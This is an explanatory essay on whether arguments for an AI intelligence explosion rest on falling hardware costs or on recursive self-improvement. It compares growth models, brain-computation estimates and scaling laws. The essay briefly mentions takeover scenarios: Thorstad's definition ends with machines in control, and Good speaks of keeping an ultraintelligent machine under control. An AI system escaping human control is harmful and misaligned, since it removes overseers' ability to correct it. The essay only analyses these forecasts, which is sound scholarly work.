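# Should the Case for an AI Intelligence Explosion Rest on Hardware Trends?

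## What an intelligence explosion is and how the arguments for it differ

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time only philosophers, futurists and a few computer scientists discussed it. The leading AI companies now aim to automate their own research and development, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, ask governments to prepare for what might follow. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

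Arguments for expecting an intelligence explosion fall into two broad families. The first extrapolates from the price of computing power, which has fallen for decades. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec projected this trend forward to a date when machines match the human brain, and then to machines far beyond it. The second relies on a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system that is good at AI research helps build a better system, which is then even better at AI research. If computing power stopped getting cheaper tomorrow, the extrapolation would lose its basis, while the feedback argument seems as if it would still hold. How far this is true depends on what each argument tries to establish and what role computers play in it.

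### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good described the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". The most quoted version is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough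 to tell us how to keep it under control".

The argument has a gap. The definition implies that the machine is a better designer than any person, but not that the gains will stay the same size or come faster. Suppose the first machine builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next improvement is 5 per cent, the one after that 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" because an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the process has to wait for something that AI cannot supply.

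### Three claims in one sentence

Good closed his paper by predicting that, more probably than not, people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and it would be the last invention they need make, since it would lead to an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity*, which brought the idea to a wider public, quoted this forecast together with Good's definition, and many readers have taken the two as one thesis. The century ended without such a machine, which refutes Good's date but not the rest of his argument.

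Arguments about an intelligence explosion involve three separate claims: that AI will reach human level by some date, that progress will then accelerate, and that the acceleration will make machines many times as capable as people before it levels off. Someone can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

Hardware trends do little to support the later claims in the case for an intelligence explosion. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg's report on a talk he gave with Carl Shulman, shows this by setting out what he called the "hardware argument" in steps. The argument is that Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, will bring cheap processors of human-brain capacity by about 2040, that these will lead to human-level AI within 30 years, and that human-level AI will lead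 to an intelligence explosion, which will therefore happen by 2070. Computers appear only in the steps that fix the date. The step from human-level AI to an explosion is Good's whole argument in one line, and data on chip prices do not support it. Sandberg found that step moderately plausible for other reasons, namely that people can copy a skilled AI system and run it fast, and that evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. He noted that critics usually attack the step from processors to AI, because having fast hardware does not mean knowing how to write the software.

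### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The claim that progress will accelerate is ambiguous because, as *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) explains, growth can be measured in absolute or relative terms. In absolute terms, going from 1 to 2 is the same gain as going from 2 to 3. In relative terms, it is the same gain as going from 2 to 4. A quantity that doubles every two years therefore accelerates in absolute terms but grows at a constant rate in relative terms.

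Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a single equation covers the main cases. The equation is dA/dt = k × A^p, where A is AI capability, k is a constant, and p determines how the speed of growth depends on the current level of A. (Ord calls the exponent r, but Chan and colleagues use r for something else.) When p = 0, the level has no effect on the speed, and growth is linear. When p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level, and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the speed, and growth is hyperbolic, which means A reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table below, A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 per year, so all three columns start at the same speed.

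| Years | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no finite value |

In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half years, and the third fifteen months. The column looks much like the exponential one for the first five years, then grows much faster.

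Exponential growth alone does not amount to an explosion. A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but does not make anyone suddenly rich. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that intelligence doubling every two years would still take twenty years. This is why hyperbolic models are appealing. Thorstad describes one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months.

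Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this happens if the relative growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A. The usual power-law models leave out this possibility, because in them any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to one to two thousand years of world population data and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, noted in October 2026, a month before that date, that the population was still finite. Thorstad uses this case to warn against extrapolating rapid growth. Population went from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection he cites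 has it flattening at around 11 billion by 2100. The warning is fair, but a hyperbola can describe a long stretch of a process correctly and be wrong only about the end, and Ord asks no more of it than that. For AI, the open question is how many orders of magnitude lie between the point where the curve starts to steepen and the point where it starts to flatten. The claim that the acceleration will go far depends on the answer, which the shape of the early curve does not settle.

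### Compute, algorithms and loops

These discussions all involve two quantities, compute and algorithmic efficiency. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them, or run research experiments. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a given level of capability requires. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach that level. In their example, better algorithms meant that matching GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, at predicting text took 700 times less training compute in 2026 than in 2019. Roughly speaking, a laboratory that kept its old machines and adopted the new methods could do what would once have taken 700 times as many machines.

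A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Cunningham and colleagues stress that almost every technology has such loops; engineers, for example, have long designed chips on computers. The effect of a loop depends on its strength, which is the percentage rise in the speed of further improvement when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent and human labour and compute stay fixed. If this number is below 1, progress fizzles out. If it is exactly 1, progress is exponential. If it is above 1, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. This number is the exponent p in Ord's equation.

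The loop can run through software or hardware. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed stock of machines. In the hardware loop, it improves the design or production of chips, which supply more compute. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually has to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

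### Three definitions in use

Current authors define an intelligence explosion differently. For Chan and colleagues, it is a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. For Cunningham and colleagues, it is AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, and they call the weaker condition that most of their paper examines "self-sustaining acceleration." The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad defines it, is that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate over many orders of magnitude, and that this growth will last until it brings about a radical break in human history, with machines in control of what happens next.

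The same scenario can count as an intelligence explosion under one definition but not another. If AI took over AI research and ten years of progress arrived in eight months before progress returned to its old pace, Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion. It would not meet the definition in terms of infinity, and whether it met Thorstad's would depend on whether those ten years of progress amounted to several orders of magnitude of intelligence. If the hyperbolic column of the table were in decades instead of years, the model would still reach infinity in finite time, after a century, but the first doubling would take fifty years and nobody alive at the start would notice an explosion.

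Researchers also disagree about what grows in an intelligence explosion. Many recent models track AI efficiency, meaning how much research labour a given quantity of compute can supply. Ord objects that this kind of model describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", in which the number of researchers grows but their ability stays the same. He treats such a model as a lower bound, since the same AI workforce could also work on making AI more intelligent.

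So an argument against one version often does not refute another. Physical limits rule out infinite capability, but they have no bearing on whether a decade of work could fit into a year. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence applies most strongly to the version he states, which involves growth by orders of magnitude and a break in history. It applies less to the compression of years of work into months, which is the more cautious definition and the closest to what a government would have to deal with. Chan and colleagues admit, however, that under this definition they have no precise way yet to say when an explosion has begun.

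### Yudkowsky's three schools

The word "singularity" adds to the confusion, because some writers use it to mean the intelligence explosion and others use it for nearly any upheaval that technology might cause. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Writers have seldom separated the terms this clearly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the subject, complained about the inconsistent usage on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) and sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

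The accelerating change school holds that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the future will bring more change than the past did. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky placed Kurzweil in this school. The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky traced to Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is wholly unpredictable, for the same reason that nobody can predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it does. The intelligence explosion school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average,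 more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts Good's school, because once machines do the research, progress should run at machine speed and no longer follow the old curve. Yudkowsky called the result of mashing the schools together "Singularity paste".

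His point applies directly to hardware. A trend in chip prices might help to date the arrival of human-level AI, but we can't use it to forecast what comes afterwards if that is supposed to break with the trend. The chain-reaction picture is also incomplete, because improvements can multiply at every round and the process can still be slow if each round takes a long time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and he shows that growth can't go to infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

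### Where hardware comes in

Hardware appears in the debate in four roles, and a slowdown in the improvement of chips would affect each differently.

In the opening steps of his hardware argument, Sandberg treats hardware as a trend and extends the data points into the future. If the trend slows, the predicted date moves later.

Hardware is also a stock, meaning the machines that already exist when somebody finds the right software. Sandberg and Shulman argued that if software is the hard part, computers will have kept improving long after they were good enough, so whoever builds the first human-level AI can immediately run a great many copies of it, or a few very fast ones. This surplus is called a hardware overhang, and it makes for a sudden explosion. The amount of hardware matters more here than its rate of growth, so a slowdown that begins after decades of building makes little difference.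 Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could already support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more compute to run than present systems do.

In the hardware loop, hardware plays its third role, as a link in the chain by which AI improves AI. AI systems already help to design chips, and Chan and colleagues mention robots that might one day automate chip production. How a slowdown in chip progress affects this loop depends on the cause of the slowdown. If human engineers can't keep up with the difficulty, a large supply of artificial engineers might restore the pace, but more engineers of any kind will not remove a physical obstacle.

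Last, hardware can limit an explosion. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues list this need among the frictions that could hold back a software-driven explosion. Sandberg and Shulman saw a similar limit in the opposite case to the overhang, where the first human-level AI needs nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. Copies of it then can't be added faster than new machines arrive, so the explosion at first grows only as fast as Moore's law. If hardware is a limit, a hardware slowdown weakens the self-improvement argument itself.

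"Hardware or self-improvement" is a poor way to put the choice because the two overlap. Self-improvement needs machines to run on, even if the argument for it needs no trend in their price, and improving those machines is one form of self-improvement. Good promised a paper without reference to transistors, but he put the cost of simulating a brain at a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human ability could become ultraintelligent "at double the cost". He also argued that a machine that refused to design its own replacement could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment". Decades later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky made the returns on cognitive reinvestment the central issue, whether the investment goes into more computing power, faster computers or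 better algorithms.

Some arguments also combine the trend with the loop. In an early essay, Yudkowsky illustrated the explosion with a "Recursive Moore's Law", in which AIs doing the research keep doubling chip speed every eighteen months while running ever faster themselves. The scenario puts a hardware trend inside a feedback loop, so it has the weaknesses of both. Replying to a critic on a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback and conceded that nothing justified assuming that the eighteen-month doubling time would hold forever.

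In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, the world should expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade, even if compute stops growing in the near term, algorithmic gains slow down and no software feedback loop takes hold. Their claim is about technology in general, whereas an intelligence explosion is about AI. It also assumes that AI can already do researchers' work, and reaching that point may depend a good deal on hardware.

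## The argument from the falling cost of computing

The best-known predictions of when human-level AI will arrive start from the price of computers. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, each estimated how much computation a human brain performs and when $1,000 would buy that much. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec expected this in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil said around 2023, and he kept that date in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

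Laid out as premises, the hardware trend argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of some number of calculations per second, and we can estimate that number.
2. The computation that $1,000 buys has grown exponentially or faster for about a century, and this growth will continue.
3. So we can calculate a date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computation, and machines as capable as people will appear at about that time.
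4. The growth continues after that date, so machines go on to far exceed human intelligence.

Both men allowed for some delay between the hardware and the intelligence. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after he expected the hardware. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) critically recounts Kurzweil's two famous forecasts, that AI will do everything a human can by 2029 and that the Singularity will follow by 2045.

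### How much a brain computes

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because he could compare the retina's work with that of a computer program. About a million nerve fibres carry its output, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image about ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions for each detection. Multiplying the three numbers gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

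Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He rated the machine at 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of that estimate, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to such a strange task. The check is weak because nobody has measured that fraction, and Moravec could have found a different one just as plausible if the machine had been ten times slower.

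Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he preferred 10^16 for a program that reproduces what each region of the brain does, and 10^19 for one that simulates every neuron and connection in detail.

These figures span a factor of 100,000 because they are estimates of different things. Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run an efficient program that does the same job as an assembly of about a thousand neurons, and he said his figure was probably too low to simulate the neurons themselves. Kurzweil's highest figure is for simulating the cells. No one knows which of these an artificial mind needs, and it may need neither. Moravec also revised his estimate. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recounts starting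 with 10^12 in the early 1970s, reaching 10^13 in the mid-1980s based on the retina, and arriving at 10^14 when he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons.

### Working out the date

A thousandfold error matters much less under an exponential trend than in most forecasts, because it amounts to only ten doublings. Moravec reported that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Reaching 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, takes about 26.6 doublings from there. He also reported that computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. For each of these doubling times, the table gives the year in which $1,000 buys as much computation as the brain performs. The middle column uses Moravec's estimate, and the columns on either side use estimates a thousand times lower and higher.

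| Doubling time | 10^11 per second | 10^14 per second | 10^17 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2007 | 2017 | 2027 |
| 18 months | 2015 | 2030 | 2045 |
| 24 months | 2023 | 2043 | 2063 |

Moravec's answer, before 2030, is close to the centre of the table. A thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by ten years if computer power doubles every year, and by twenty if it doubles every two years. A six-month error in the doubling time moves his central date by about thirteen years, so the pace of the trend deserves at least as much scrutiny as the neuroscience.

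Kurzweil's dates look firmer because his curve gets steeper. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted the formula log S = 6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y and the logarithm is to base 10. S reaches 10^16 when the power of 3.4 equals 27/6, or 4.5, which happens around the start of 2023. It reaches 10^19 when that power equals 5, which happens in 2031. A thousandfold change in the brain estimate therefore moves the date by less than nine years. Kurzweil could say that errors of several orders of magnitude hardly matter, but this holds only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

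Kurzweil gave a reason for the steepening. In his model, the power of computers is proportional to what engineers know about building them, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the power of the computers they have. This produces ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. So the trend he extrapolated already involves a feedback loop, although human engineers are part of it.

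In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil also works through equations in which knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejected them because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. He could also derive that curve by assuming that the growth rate rises with the logarithm of knowledge. Ord describes this case as faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, so Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

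### How the trend has held up

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The company rates the card at about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, slightly over 10^14. This comparison favours Moravec, because it counts each operation of a specialised chip as one general-purpose instruction and leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer. Even so, his forecast was close for one that covered three decades.

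Kurzweil forecast 2 × 10^16 by 2023, and by the same measure the card reaches only about 1/200 of that. He had assumed, however, that brain-like calculations would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and chips now do include circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Nvidia's best figure for the card in 4-bit arithmetic is about 3.4 × 10^15, a sixth of what Kurzweil forecast in 2001 and a third of what he forecast in 2005. He was a few years too early by the 4-bit measure and much further off by the stricter one. Supercomputers reached 2 × 10^16 in 2012, two years later than he expected.

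The steepening did not continue. The RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in October 2022 at $1,599, did about 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Before adjusting for inflation, the 2025 card does only about 1 per cent more per dollar, and most of its advantage is in low-precision arithmetic. The number of transistors on the chip rose from 76 billion to 92 billion in a little over two years, when Moore's law in its usual form would have more than doubled it. Transistor counts on Nvidia's data-centre chips have grown faster, from 208 billion in the Blackwell design of 2024 to 336 billion in the Rubin design it presented in January 2026. That is still slower than a doubling every two years, and each of these products joins two large pieces of silicon, which adds transistors without making them cheaper. As of 2026, chips are still improving, but Kurzweil's curve required the doubling time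 to be under a year by now.

The physicist Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the speed of growth is proportional both to how much has grown already and to how much is left to grow. Early on, an S-curve looks like an exponential. The two differ by 15 per cent when the S-curve has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, so by the time an observer can plainly see the bend, only about a sevenfold increase remains.

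When no bend is visible, this reasoning gives only a lower limit, because the ceiling must be at least seven times higher but could be a million times higher. Modis gets an upper limit by adding that a process cannot seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. He compares it to a tree seedling, which rabbits can still eat while it is less than a tenth of its full height. From this and three historical cases, he concludes that at most a fourteenfold increase remains. This conclusion relies too heavily on the seedling analogy, and his own example shows the danger. The S-curve he fitted to Moore's law levels off near 10 billion transistors per processor in the late 2020s, but Apple's M1, a laptop processor, already had 16 billion in 2020.

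Kurzweil agreed that any single technology follows an S-curve. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over, as integrated circuits had taken over from separate transistors, and transistors from vacuum tubes. Modis answers that a series of S-curves sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The larger curve probably does level off eventually, since Kurzweil too expected physical limits within a couple of centuries, but Modis's argument doesn't establish when. His later paper, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, adds that an exponential trend in history's great turning points would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Someone who counts the rise of deep learning as a turning point would disagree that none appeared.

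### Where the software comes from

Even if the hardware arrives on schedule, the software still has to be developed. Kurzweil himself wrote that the hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that many observers accepted the hardware forecast and that the software was the controversial part.

Moravec had evidence that software follows hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI researchers lost funding and kept working on machines of about 1 MIPS. They made little progress in those thirty years. After 1990 the power available to them doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read printed text, recognise continuous speech and steer cars across the country. In the 1970s Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had held that existing computers were fast enough and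 that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Developments since then support Moravec more than McCarthy, but they show only that a shortage of computing power can hold software back, not that a given amount of power will produce the right software within a given number of years.

Kurzweil's main plan for the software was to copy it from the brain. He expected that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his argument that the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year, that models of the brain follow soon after the data, and that understanding therefore grows exponentially too. AI Impacts notes that he never measured this progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware, so nothing shows that the software would be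 ready in time. Companies built today's leading AI systems without scanning any brains, by training neural networks on enormous quantities of text. Kurzweil had also mentioned this route in 2001, when he wrote that computers would one day read all of the world's literature. He deserves credit for that prediction, but he could not have derived it from the falling price of computing.

The opening post of the LessWrong forum thread *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* gives "Moore's Law hence AI!" as the weakest argument on the optimists' side. One of its examples is a writer named Eder, who reasoned in 1994 that brains had a million times the raw power of computers, that computers doubled in power every two years, and that computers would therefore match brains in 40 years. The arithmetic is right, since a million is about twenty doublings. The post objects that such forecasters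 never explain why a computer as fast as a brain should cause an AI to emerge, and argues that anyone who thinks software matters ought to model software progress.

Several replies in the thread defend a more modest version of the argument. One commenter points out that if computers had stayed at the level of the 1970s, the best algorithms for human-level AI might be too demanding even to experiment with. Another quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who argues in *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* that more computing power makes the design problem itself easier, because researchers can search through more candidate programs and the program they are looking for doesn't have to be as efficient.

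One commenter goes further and argues that enough computing power would fully make up for poor algorithms. Theorists have already described methods that would behave intelligently given enough computation, such as AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. Even if algorithms never improved, such a method would need a fixed amount of computation, which exponential growth in computing power would eventually supply. The logic is sound, but the gap may be enormous. If a method needed 10^100 times the power of present machines, closing the gap would take 332 doublings, or about five centuries at 18 months each, and another commenter doubts that the visible universe could supply the computation. Legg's version of the argument is more useful because it requires only that cheaper computation widens the range of programs worth trying. It fits well with later experience of neural networks,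 whose abilities have grown with the compute used to train them.

The choice of $1,000 also affected Moravec's forecast. He thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer "to develop one ersatz-human" when people were cheap, so AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computation cost less than a person. Companies now spend far more than $20 million on the machines that train a single AI system, because millions of people can use copies of the result. Moravec recognized this advantage in the same paper, where he wrote that big computers at the factory would do the learning and that every customer's copy would be "born" fully educated. If he had applied this to his forecast, he would have looked at what the largest computers could do and predicted an earlier date.

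### Faster machines and better thinking

Even with working software, more computation might only produce the same thoughts sooner. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion (a rapid increase in computing resources) from an intelligence explosion. He imagines a virtual world full of software minds. If faster computers speed up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds become no more intelligent. They notice only that the outside world seems to slow down, while outsiders see the same events happen faster.

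The result changes if only the minds speed up. Each then has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, though Hutter suspects there is a limit to what anyone can work out from a fixed amount of information. He also observes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. More computation helps only if the algorithm uses it. Some search and planning programs reach the best possible answer given unlimited time, but many learning programs level off below it.

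This objection is easy to overstate. A researcher who could do a year's thinking in a day would be formidable even if the thinking were no better, and speed might be enough for an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, years of progress in months. The distinction between speed and quality is a stronger objection to the claim that machines will become "a billion times" as intelligent as people, because the billion in Kurzweil's forecasts is a count of calculations. Hutter himself thought that an intelligence explosion on fixed computing resources seemed implausible, even with better algorithms, and this view is a problem for those who want to drop hardware from the case.

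### From steady growth to an explosion

The price trend describes the same steady growth before and after the human level. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, and its own working definition is an exponential rise in intelligence. But computing power has already grown by about 60 per cent a year for decades, improving ten-billion-fold in total, and Princeton CITP observes that the effect on society was gradual. People do not want computation for its own sake, and turning it into something they do want, such as better health, tends to bring diminishing returns.

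Computer chess is the clearest case. Strength is measured in Elo points, and a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of the time. For more than thirty years, computing power grew exponentially and the performance of the algorithms grew at a similar rate, while the rating of the best programs rose in a nearly straight line. Moravec's history of the game shows the same pattern for an earlier period. Chess programs went from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. They gained about 1,900 points over 23 doublings, or roughly 80 points per doubling, and some of those points came from better ideas. A program that gains 80 points should score about 61 per cent against its earlier version.

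A defender of the trend can reply that the straight line depends on the scale. Elo points are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Hutter gives a more extreme example, in which a chess program's skill creeps up towards perfect play and a change of units makes the same progress look infinite. The reply is fair, so chess cannot show that intelligence in general grows slowly. But it doesn't help the hardware trend argument much, because that argument is based on calculations per second and includes no scale for intelligence.

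Kurzweil's date for the Singularity rests on a judgement about when computing capacity has become impressive enough, since no change in the rate of growth marks it. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world will be spending a trillion dollars a year on computers. Each year's new machines will then perform 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of humanity. AI Impacts finds no clear reason why that much capacity would transform society if matching the whole human race had not.

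### Defenders who do without the trend

Several of the people who take an intelligence explosion most seriously do not use this argument, so refuting Kurzweil's curve does not weaken their case. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to an intelligence explosion. They say they will not assume that Moore's law continues, that hardware determines the progress of software, that technological trends stay exponential, or that faster computers mean faster thought. They cite the philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Jack Copeland for this last reservation. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions the long historical pattern of ever faster growth but places little weight on it, and he tells readers that "this is not a book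 about 'technological acceleration' or 'exponential growth'".

They can give up the curve because the price of a calculation does not start falling faster once it passes the figure for the human brain. Any acceleration has to come from what the new machines do for research. Prices do help predict when such machines might become affordable, and Moravec's record suggests that such forecasts can be right about hardware to within a decade or so. The date for human-level AI is less certain because it also depends on software.

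## How much AI progress has come from more computing power

Moravec and Kurzweil had to guess how much computation intelligence requires, but defenders of the hardware view can now cite the record of neural networks. Since about 2010, developers have trained these networks with several times more compute each year, and the networks have kept getting more capable. If capability rises predictably with training compute, forecasters can use a forecast of compute to roughly predict capability, without estimating how much computation the brain performs.

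### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates the compute used in training to the resulting model's performance. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. They measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who named their model Chinchilla. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives it as C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5, where C is the compute needed to reach loss L. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute and data, because text is never fully predictable. The last column of the table converts the loss into the number of equally likely continuations the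 model is in effect choosing between.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Avoidable part of the loss | Equivalent number of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 10.3 |
| 10^23 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 7.4 |
| 10^25 | 1.84 | 0.15 | 6.3 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss, so the first increase in the table lowers the loss by 0.32 and the second by 0.16.

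In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord drew attention to how much extra compute each improvement requires. In the first widely used scaling law, published by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, loss is inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of compute, so halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. The Chinchilla law looks less demanding mainly because only the avoidable part of the loss has to halve. Under either law, a developer who wants steady improvement must keep multiplying the compute.

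A small fall in loss can still make a large difference to what a model can do, so loss may be the wrong measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, is broader. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope that works out at about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. That is close to the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and its later model Claude Opus 4.8. The gain per tenfold increase has looked nearly constant over many orders of magnitude, which is good evidence that compute matters. It also confirms Ord's point, since every further 15 points takes ten times as much compute as the last.

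### The Bitter Lesson

The classic statement of the hardware view is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation win in the end, and by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had each tried to build their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped only for a while, and the breakthroughs came from searching more positions or learning from more data. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers would have preferred their own insights to succeed.

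In the essay, Sutton argued that the algorithms that matter are search and learning, because they keep improving as computers grow. His view still leaves a role for algorithmic progress, since people had to invent these methods. If he is right, the most valuable ideas in AI are those that turn extra compute into extra capability, and it is hard to say how much of the resulting progress comes from the idea and how much from the compute.

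### Better chips and bigger budgets

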